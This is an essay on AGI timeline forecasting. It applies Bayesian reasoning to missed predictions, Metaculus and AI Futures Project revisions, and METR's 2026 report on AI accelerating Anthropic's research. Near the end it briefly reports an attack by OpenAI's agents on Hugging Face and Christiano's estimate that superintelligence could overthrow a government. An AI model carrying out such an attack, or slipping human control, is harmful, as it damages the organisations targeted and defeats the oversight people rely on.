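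In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if it gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

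In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), one of the AI Futures forecasters, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, not just one or two. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thought an international agreement was probably necessary. He wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiated one. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

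If governments imposed such a slowdown, it would neither refute nor confirm a forecast that was conditional on no slowdown. But a slowdown can account for only as much delay as it caused. Neither company's 2026 pause accounts for more than a few weeks of delay so far, so if AGI arrived three years late, almost all of the delay would need another explanation.

The pauses can also change an unconditional forecast before any date has passed. In the earlier example, the chance of AGI by 2040 was 70% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown was 50%. If events in 2026 raised the chance of a slowdown to 70%, the overall chance of AGI by 2040 would fall from 45% to 35%, even though nothing about the technology had changed.

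People can disagree about how much the pauses should raise that chance. In June, Anthropic had already suggested an international mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that the suggestion was a genuine call to slow down. Genewein and colleagues think commercial and military competition may override the pressure for restraint, especially without effective international enforcement.

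It can also be hard to tell whether a company has slowed down out of caution or because it is having trouble. A developer with a disappointing new model has a reason to describe the delay as a safety measure. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, to check whether the companies keep their promises about safety and pacing. These evaluators could also see whether a company had chosen not to train a promising model despite having idle chips, or had run out of ways to make a better one.

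## What it shows when a predicted date passes

A forecast can lose support well before its date arrives. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance of happening by 2030 should become slightly less confident in that forecast with every year that passes without the event. They may still have good reason to think the event is more likely to happen next year than it was in any previous year.

### A letter and eight drawers

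Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explained how both can be true. You are looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that it is in your desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. You open seven drawers and find nothing. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk?

One student simplified the problem by imagining ten equally likely places for the letter, eight in drawers and two somewhere else. After seven empty drawers, three places remain, and one of them is a drawer. So the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to one third, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to one third.

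With n drawers, i of them already searched, and a starting chance L that the letter is in the desk, the formulas are

$$P(\text{in the desk}) = \frac{L(n-i)}{n-iL} \qquad P(\text{in the next drawer}) = \frac{L}{n-iL}$$

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

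People find this surprisingly hard. Of the 61 students in the main experiment, only 12 saw that one chance falls while the other rises, and none got the numbers right. About two thirds of the answers treated one of the chances as a fixed property of the desk, including one that said, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!"

The problem became easier when Falk and colleagues drew a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. A third of a new group then solved it. But none of them could solve the same problem when it was about waiting for a late bus that might have stopped running. A reader of *Hope Function*, a post about the experiment, thought that people actually at the stop at 11:59 would realise a bus was unlikely to come before midnight. That may be true of a bus, but people have much less practice at waiting several decades.

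If someone gives a singularity by 2030 a probability of 100%, the years that pass without one before then can't lower their confidence, because with L = 1 the first formula always gives 1. Similarly, in one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, and he would be just as sure after finding nothing in the first five.

### Vinge's window

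Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probabilities, so suppose he put 90% on the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, spread evenly, and 10% on later or never. Each of those years then starts with about 3.5%.

Suppose superhuman intelligence has not arrived by the end of 2026. The forecast gave a 13.8% chance that it would arrive from 2027 to 2030, and a 10% chance that it would arrive later or never. The probability of arrival by 2030 should therefore now be 13.8/23.8, or about 58%, and the probability of arrival in 2027 should be 3.45/23.8, or about 14.5%.

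| No arrival by the end of | Chance of arrival by 2030 | Chance of arrival in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 90% | 3.5% |
| 2009 | 88% | 4.2% |
| 2019 | 79% | 7.2% |
| 2026 | 58% | 14.5% |
| 2029 | 26% | 26% |

In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) wrote that friends were asking him whether the singularity was on schedule, and that he stood by the window he gave in 1993. On these numbers he was right to keep it, because the first five years of the window should have lowered his confidence by only two percentage points, and most of the drop comes near the end of the window.

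The result depends heavily on how someone distributes the 90% within the window:

| Chance per year within the window | Chance of arrival by 2030, at the end of 2026 | Chance of arrival in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 2005 to 2030 | 72% | 17% |
| Stays the same | 58% | 14.5% |
| Rises to a peak in the middle, then falls | 33% | 13% |
| Falls steadily from 2005 to 2030 | 20% | 8% |

Vinge based his dates on improving hardware, which would have made later years more likely than earlier ones, so the top row probably fits his reasoning best. The years that have passed are much stronger evidence against someone who expected a breakthrough around 2010, even if that person would also have said "between 2005 and 2030".

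The probability a forecast gives to "later or never" matters as much as how it spreads the rest over the predicted period. If Vinge's "surprised" meant a 1% chance of later or never, and the rest was spread evenly, the probability of arrival by 2030 would still be 94%. If it meant a 30% chance, the probability would be only 26%.

### Late or never

If the singularity has not happened by 2030, that will not show whether it is late or will never come. It would not have happened by then in either case, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two.

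Suppose the original 10% was split into 5% for a singularity after 2030 and 5% for never. If none has come by the end of 2026, each grows to 21%. If none has come by the end of 2030, each reaches 50%, and the chance that the singularity ever comes has dropped from 95% to 50%. But if the original split was 9% for after 2030 and 1% for never, that chance drops only from 99% to 90%.

Two people could therefore see the same predicted period pass without a singularity and reasonably draw very different conclusions. How the missed date should change their belief in a singularity depends on how they divided the last 10% before the wait began. Hardly anyone who makes such forecasts writes that down.

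### Laplace's rule

The yearly chance rises in Vinge's window because the window has an end. Suppose instead that AGI has the same unknown chance q of arriving each year. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace handled such problems by treating every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start.

If q is the yearly chance, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. Failures therefore shift belief towards small values of q. To find the chance of success in the next year, weight each value of q by this probability and take the average:

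$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(1-q)^n\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^n\,dq} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

After one failed year, the chance of success in the next year is one in three, and after ten it is one in twelve. The chance falls because each failed year suggests that the problem is hard, whereas finding a drawer empty in a search leaves fewer places to look.

Laplace's rule gives a silly answer at the beginning, when n is 0 and the chance is one half. Nobody starting work on AI in the 1950s had good reason to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year.

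### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adapted the rule by choosing a more sensible chance for the first year. Call that chance p. His starting distribution for q is proportional to

$$(1-q)^{1/p-2}$$

which has an average of p. Each failure multiplies it by another (1 − q). After n failures the exponent is n + 1/p − 2, so the distribution has the same form as before, with n + 1/p in place of 1/p. The chance of AGI in the next year is therefore

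$$\frac{1}{n + 1/p}$$

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the model treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. If p, the probability of success in the first year, is one half, the model is Laplace's rule. A smaller p has the same effect as adding imaginary failures before the real ones.

Davidson started counting in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and his central value for p was 1 in 300. There had been 70 failed years by the end of 2026, which gives these results:

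| Chance in the first year (p) | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

If the yearly chance of AGI started at 1 in 300 (0.33%), seventy years of failure have lowered it only to 0.27%. Anyone who thought from the start that AGI would be this hard should change their forecast very little because of the wait so far.

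Davidson's central estimate was about 8% for AGI by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%. His estimate is higher than the table suggests because he also counted trials in years of work by researchers and in computing power, both of which have grown quickly. For example, if the past seventy years count as 70 trials and the next ten contain as much research, those ten add another 70 trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 2.6% to 16%.

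A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the whole method useless and doubted that AGI research had a clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. The objection is serious because the table shows that the answer still depends mostly on p after seventy years of data.

Counting years also leaves out all evidence of progress. Davidson's formula gives the same chance for 2027 now, when AI writes most of the code at some AI companies, as it would if AI still could not hold a conversation. The formula is a reasonable starting point for people who know nothing about the technology, but as a forecast for 2027 it omits nearly everything that people on either side of the debate consider important.

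### Why an honest date can recede

Suppose a forecaster is confident that the yearly chance of AGI, or hazard rate, is 5%. The median wait is then about 13.5 years, because 0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5. If a year passes without AGI, the yearly chance and the median wait stay the same, so the median date moves one year later. This forecaster would have predicted mid-2023 at the start of 2010 and mid-2033 at the start of 2020, using the same 5% estimate both times.

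Other beliefs make the date recede at other speeds:

| Belief about the yearly chance | Chance for the next year as the wait goes on | Movement of the median date per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount on each year of a fixed window | Rises | Half a year later |
| Constant and known | Stays the same | One year later |
| Constant but unknown, as in Laplace's rule | Falls | Two years later |

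The last row follows from Laplace's formula. After n years of failure, the median wait is n + 1 years, so each further year of failure lengthens the remaining wait by one year and moves the median date two years later.

A receding date is therefore not proof of bad faith. A forecaster who gives a technology a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, will honestly keep putting the median date about twenty years away. A date that never moves can be more suspicious. Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since at least 2002. If 2029 is his median, either evidence for an earlier date has almost exactly offset the delay implied by each year without human-level AI, or he has not been revising his forecast.

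Actual forecasts of when AGI will arrive often combine these patterns. *Forecasting AGI*, an analysis of prediction markets, endorses a forecast in which the probability that AGI has arrived rises quickly until 2029 and more slowly afterward. If AGI has not arrived by then, it may be harder to build than people expected, and governments will have had more time to agree on a pause.

Some rules for choosing a date would keep moving it later as time passes. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that most people who ever wonder when AGI will arrive will live shortly before it does. If the number of such people doubles every five years, half of them live in the last five years before AGI, so a typical person in this group should expect it within about five years. But people could have used the same argument in 1970 or 1990. It would be wrong in almost every year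 people used it, even though half of all the people who ever used it would be right.

The chance of arrival by a fixed date is easier to check than the median arrival date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, including 5% for the coming year. If the year passes without AGI, that alone should lower the chance by 2040 to 45/95, or about 47%. A forecaster who still says 50% needs evidence from that year that AGI by 2040 is more likely than they had thought.

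### Metaculus's dates since August 2025

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, offers a real series to compare with these speeds. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks about a single system that can pass several tests of ordinary intellectual ability. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a higher bar, which includes robotics. These were the medians:

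| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| 20 October 2025 | 9 May 2027 | October 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

From August 2025 to June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later in just under ten months, or about one and a half years per year. That is faster than it would move under a constant hazard rate but slower than under Laplace's rule. The forecasters could therefore have postponed the date only because time had passed without such an AI arriving and they had become less sure how hard the problem was.

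But according to Metaculus, five of those 14 months came in the ten days between 20 and 30 October 2025. The passage of ten days cannot explain a shift that large, so the cause must be either news or a change in who was forecasting. How fast the forecast moves over a few months is therefore a rough guide at best.

By 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median date for weakly general AI was almost ten months earlier than it had been in June. Over the whole 14 months, the median moved only four and a half months later, which is slower than any of the three patterns predicts. The lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so the forecasters gave at least a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Some may have thought that an existing system would pass the tests if someone ran them, and others may have left old forecasts in place.

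The median for the stronger question moved four months earlier between the end of October 2025 and June 2026, and another 27 months earlier by October 2026. Waiting alone cannot move a median earlier, so the forecasters must have seen evidence of faster progress, or more optimistic people must have joined them. METR's report on Anthropic cannot be the cause, because it came out on 5 November.

The medians also don't show that forecasters became more doubtful about both a very early and a very late arrival of general AI. According to the figures Metaculus showed in June 2026, the lower quartile had moved from October 2028 to March 2029 since October 2025, while the upper quartile had moved from 2045 to 2041.

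Over a longer period, the forecasts have also moved both earlier and later. Soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, the median for the stronger question was October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year before, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The median later slipped to 2033 and is now about a year earlier than the 2023 forecast. The community's date for the weaker system was 2026 and has since slipped by about a year.

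Individual forecasters have moved in both directions too. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that most of the forecasters it followed moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. After METR's report, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, as quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. (A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.) Zvi complains that many people should have made such changes months before they did. That may be fair, but it is very different from accusing them of endlessly postponing the date.

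### When postponement counts against a theory

A missed date should count more heavily against a theory the higher the probability it gave to the event happening by then. If the theory gave a 50% chance, a miss halves its odds relative to a rival that ruled out the event in that period. If it gave 90%, a miss cuts those odds to a tenth of their previous value.

The effects of repeated misses multiply. Suppose someone starts with 80% confidence in a theory, or odds of 4 to 1. Its supporters forecast a median wait of twenty years, and repeat the forecast twice as each period passes without the event. After sixty years, the odds are 4 × 1/8, or 1 to 2, and confidence has fallen to 33%. If the supporters had instead given the event a 90% chance of happening in each twenty-year period, the odds would be 4 to 1,000, and confidence would be 0.4%.

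Missed forecasts should count separately only if they cover periods that don't overlap. A forecaster who repeats every year that the median is ten years away will have made ten forecasts after ten years, but only one ten-year period will have passed, so the penalty is one halving rather than ten.

Supporters whose predicted date passes also need new evidence to be as confident in a new date. If someone thinks, when Vinge's window closes, that the singularity is as likely to come later as never, then to justify giving 90% to a new window they need evidence that is at least nine times as probable if the singularity is coming as it is if it never will.

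The best way to tell whether a theory is late or wrong is to check the earlier steps it predicts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, but what they expected within six months generally happened within six to 18 months. A theory with this record needs later dates. Von Foerster's population curve had a much worse problem, which a later doomsday could not fix, because growth slowed when the equation required it to speed up.

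Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines another forecast that is about to fall due, which Anthropic sent to the US government in March 2025. The company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Anthropic attached no probability to the forecast, so nobody can calculate exactly how much a miss should count against the company's view. If "expect" meant 60%, a miss would cut the odds on that view to 40% of what they were, and if it meant 90%, to 10%. The delay to Anthropic's next model would account for a miss of several weeks, but not one of several years. By the summer of 2027, outside researchers could usefully count the disciplines in which AI does match the best people, then count again a year later to see whether the number is still growing.

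## How far new evidence should move a forecast

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Lifland's previous forecast had been about 2030. Evidence can justify a change that large, but probability theory limits how often a careful forecaster should make one and how much of it they should be able to predict.

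### Shifts you can see coming

Take the earlier forecast with a 20% chance of being right, which new evidence would raise to 43% and a lack of evidence would lower to 11%. The evidence had a 28% chance of appearing, so the average of the two possible results is 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, which is 20% again. In general,

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

Before you look at the evidence, the average of the probabilities you might end up with must equal the one you have now. Yudkowsky called this "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay with that title. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because they believed witches pretended to be virtuous. A judge who reasons like this learns nothing from the woman's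 life, and should have been just as sure of her guilt before hearing about it.

A forecaster who can foresee which way they will revise a probability should revise it now. For example, anyone who was certain that Anthropic's promised analysis of its own pace would raise their estimate, whatever it contained, had no reason to wait for the analysis before raising it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to himself in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had thought about the dangers of AI for years and had expected it to reach the level of systems such as GPT-4, but seeing those systems still made the dangers feel more real to him. He argued that people should ask how worried they would be if they saw much more advanced AI up close, and worry accordingly now.

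"Accordingly" means in proportion to how likely they are to see the evidence. Suppose you think there is an even chance that AI will match top scientists by 2030. If it does, you would give superintelligence by 2040 an 80% chance, and if it doesn't, 20%. Your probability today should be the average of the two, 50%. If you say 25% because superintelligence feels remote, you contradict your other estimates.

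Large revisions also have to be rare. If someone gives an event a 4% chance, there can be at most an 8% chance that their forecast ever rises to 50%. If it rose that high more often, and the event happened in half of those cases, the event would happen more than 4% of the time.

None of this applies directly to medians. Suppose you are 60% sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 and 40% sure that it will arrive in 2048, and tomorrow you will learn which. Your median today is 2028. Tomorrow it will be either 2028 or 2048, with a probability-weighted average of 2036, so you can expect your median to move later on average even if you have made no mistake. To check a forecaster for foreseeable shifts, you need their probability of arrival by a fixed date.

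### How much a forecast should move in total

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They add up the squares of all the changes in a forecaster's probability, from the starting value p₀ until the question resolves. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule with sound starting beliefs, the expected total is

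$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = p_0(1 - p_0)$$

The right-hand side measures the initial uncertainty, which is greatest at 50%. The equation holds because tomorrow's possible probabilities average out to today's, so the expected squared change equals the expected rise in p². Adding up all the changes gives the expected final value of p² minus p₀². The final probability is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square. Its expected value is p₀, so the total is p₀ − p₀².

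In the example that starts at 20%, the evidence contributes 0.28 × 0.23² + 0.72 × 0.09², or about 0.02. The later jump to 0 or 1 contributes 0.14 on average. The total is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8.

People who overreact to news have to move back later, so their totals are too high on average, while people who update too little when they should be learning can have totals that are too low. But the equation only describes an average. A perfectly rational forecaster might give an event a 10% chance and hear nothing more until it happens. The change from 10% to 100% adds 0.81 to the total, nine times the expected 0.09, and this will happen on one such question in ten.

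With 100 unrelated questions like that, an average of 0.18 would be almost four standard errors too high, and you could reasonably conclude that the forecaster was overreacting. A hundred questions about when AI will reach various milestones would be much less useful, because a single piece of news can move them all.

### The AI Futures dates up to August 2026

The AI Futures Project has published enough revisions to test these rules, as long as you don't confuse its milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher could replace all the company's human researchers too. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, which is how the group defines AGI.

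Mixing up these milestones can hide a revision. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029, but in November he expected one in 2027. A reader who compared the November forecast with his August median for an Automated Coder, which was November 2027, could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still working on the scenario. It suggests reading *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

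In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one did. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025). The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence in 2034, and quoted Kokotajlo's own date as "around 2030". A correction from the group, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, points out that the three years are measured from the group's old most likely year. Kokotajlo's own median moved later by only about two years.

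The medians for an Automated Coder then moved earlier twice:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons for the April revision. METR had improved its test suite and measured new models, and time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

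By simple extrapolation, going from a horizon of one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or about 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one. Lowering the requirement from three years to one saves another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Anyone could check the data behind the faster doubling time, but the lower requirement was a judgement, and another forecaster equally impressed by Opus 4.6 could have left it at three years. The group's median for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

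By August the group had added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. The simplest version of the coding method assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially, where u is how many times as fast AI makes coders. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder required u to reach 20. So u − 1 had to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If u − 1 doubled every 3.5 months instead, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after a correction for one unusually good model, the date would be late 2027.

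All three methods gave similar dates, which the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* took as somewhat encouraging. However, the methods only set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The rest of the model was the same each time, so the similar dates could not reveal a mistake in it.

Dates that move later and then earlier again aren't necessarily just guesses, though critics could object that they are. The group's medians don't give the probabilities needed for Augenblick and Rabin's test, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose Kokotajlo's chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 was 55% in April 2025, then 35%, 55%, 70% and finally 85% in November 2026. The squared changes add up to 0.125. The remaining uncertainty is 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.128, so the expected total movement by the time the question is settled is 0.253. His initial uncertainty was 0.55 × 0.45, or about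 0.248, so this much back-and-forth movement is almost exactly what a rational forecaster should expect.

### Filtering the model

METR's November figures were far outside what the model used by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had predicted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the group took these figures to mean that AI's contribution alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. (If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.) They judged this to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

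Less than three months earlier, even in the fastest version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been less than 4%. The forecasters kept the model and conditioned it on the new figure. The model simulates many histories, each with different values for unknown quantities, such as how quickly research returns diminish. The forecasters discarded the histories that did not match METR's estimate and looked at when the superhuman AI researcher arrived in the rest.

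This applies Bayes' rule by counting. The more likely a value makes a 1.7-fold speed-up, the more of the simulated histories with that value remain. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 histories would have reached 1.7.

They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
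| Staff-reported gains in productivity keep growing | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research handed to AI keeps growing | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on Epoch's index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, filtered on 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the full model's date later, because it removed many of the simulated histories that were accelerating fastest. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is very fast, with the part of the speed-up above 1 growing from 0.2 to 0.7 and so doubling every 3.3 months. But most simulated histories that reached 1.7 in November were accelerating even faster than that.

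The forecasters all said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive sometime in 2027, rather than simply adopting February 2027 as the date. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### Parameters, model or measurement

Filtering assumes that METR's estimate is correct and that the model has the right structure, so the whole surprise has to come from the unknown quantities, or parameters. In the surviving histories, one or often several parameters have values that the forecasters had thought unlikely, and the model is least tested at those values.

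When a model gives a 4% chance to something that then happens, you should also become less confident in the model. Suppose you were 90% sure that its structure was roughly right, and thought that a speed-up of 1.7 had a 20% chance if it was wrong. The weights are now 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for the structure being roughly right and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for it being wrong, so your confidence in the model should fall to 64%. Much of your forecast should then come from other methods. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model, including missing mechanisms and bad parameter values, and reached no firm conclusion.

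The measurement could also be wrong. Let a "fast world" be one in which AI is already greatly accelerating AI research, and suppose you gave it a 5% chance before the study. A report like METR's would be 90% likely in a fast world. How far it should move you depends on how often a slow world would produce the same report:

| Chance of such a report in a slow world | Likelihood ratio | New chance of a fast world |
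|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 83% |
| 3% | 30 | 61% |
| 15% | 6 | 24% |
| 30% | 3 | 14% |

Two people who both trust METR and started with the same belief could therefore end up at 61% and 24% because they disagree about how often false alarms occur. To resolve that disagreement, a forecaster needs to know how often test scores accelerate for other reasons, and how often capable investigators then credit AI by mistake. The size of the reported speed-up does not provide either rate.

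Test scores have accelerated for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Infobae, METR also warned that growth in the years before the speed-up might have been unusually slow.

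METR did consider rival causes. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. That makes a false alarm less likely, but 3% still looks too low, because there is already one large acceleration on record that AI did not cause.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

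Anthropic's redactions make the chance of a false alarm hard to judge. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, whatever Anthropic removed from the report of about 100 pages, METR could still describe how much access it had and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on that material.

Readers therefore have METR's judgement as evidence, but not most of the evidence behind it. Suppose METR's staff would reach this conclusion 80% of the time if AI was the main cause, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The conclusion then has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the reader. The hidden evidence might have a ratio of 50 for someone who had seen it, but readers can't use that number unless they trust METR to have interpreted the evidence correctly.

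The redactions are weak evidence about the speed-up. A company with a real method for accelerating research would want to hide it, but a company might also redact text only to protect its data on computing power and staff. Zvi thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one. METR did call the hidden evidence its most informative, but informative evidence can narrow an estimate without raising it.

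Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can check Anthropic properly when it depends on the company's cooperation. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate most urgently needed far more concrete evidence, and better evidence.

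There is some reason to think METR was not just repeating what Anthropic wanted to hear. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and then said that the public version understated the acceleration. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress, so METR's finding could contradict the company without harming it.

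### Reports that share a source

By mid-November, METR's study, the AI Futures update, Zvi's posts and many newspaper articles all supported the same conclusion. Suppose you start with a 10% chance of a fast world, or odds of 1 to 9, and read three reports that each have a likelihood ratio of 4 in its favor. If the reports are independent, their ratios multiply to 64 and your probability rises to 88%. If all three rely on the same study, the combined ratio is still 4 and your probability rises to 31%.

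The extrapolations in the AI Futures table overlap in the same way. They use Anthropic's test scores, its staff's reports of their own productivity, its record of tasks handed to AI, and METR's analysis of the company. If Anthropic's figures are too high, several of the dates will be too early at once. A similar problem arose in the spring, after Claude Mythos Preview came out. Outside estimates on Epoch's index seemed to put the model on trend, while Anthropic's own index put it far ahead. A commenter on a post by Todd pointed out that both used the same Anthropic data.

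Forecasters also learn from one another, and Mother Jones calls the groups most worried about AI "a small world". In August Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for coding speed than the surveys implied, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. That is sensible, but anyone who then treats the three men's forecasts as independent evidence counts some opinions twice.

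Revenue would be a more independent check, because it comes from customers. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But this acceleration could happen without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. By November, people on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast were discussing why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

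The podcast's guest was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano thought that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In 2023 he had given very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, as Patel quotes him in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*.

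If the old and new numbers described the same event, a rational forecaster who started at 15% could have up to a 45% chance of reaching one in three at some point, so the change is not suspicious in itself. The change is also only partly a response to METR. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano was already warning in September, two months before the study, of a possible loss of control "in the very near term". He then thought AI might fully automate AI research in several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*.

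His November lectures also drew on other evidence. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, pointed to AI's rapid automation of mathematics and to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The progress in mathematics is evidence of how quickly AI might take over research, but the attack mainly concerns whether people could control such systems, so it should do little to change anyone's forecast dates.

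### Too late or too far

Zvi argues that anyone who made a major revision after METR's report had made a mistake earlier. By conservation of expected evidence, he is right if they could have predicted the report's findings, and they could have predicted some of them. About six weeks earlier, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A forecaster who took Anthropic's figure seriously in September would have had less to revise in November.

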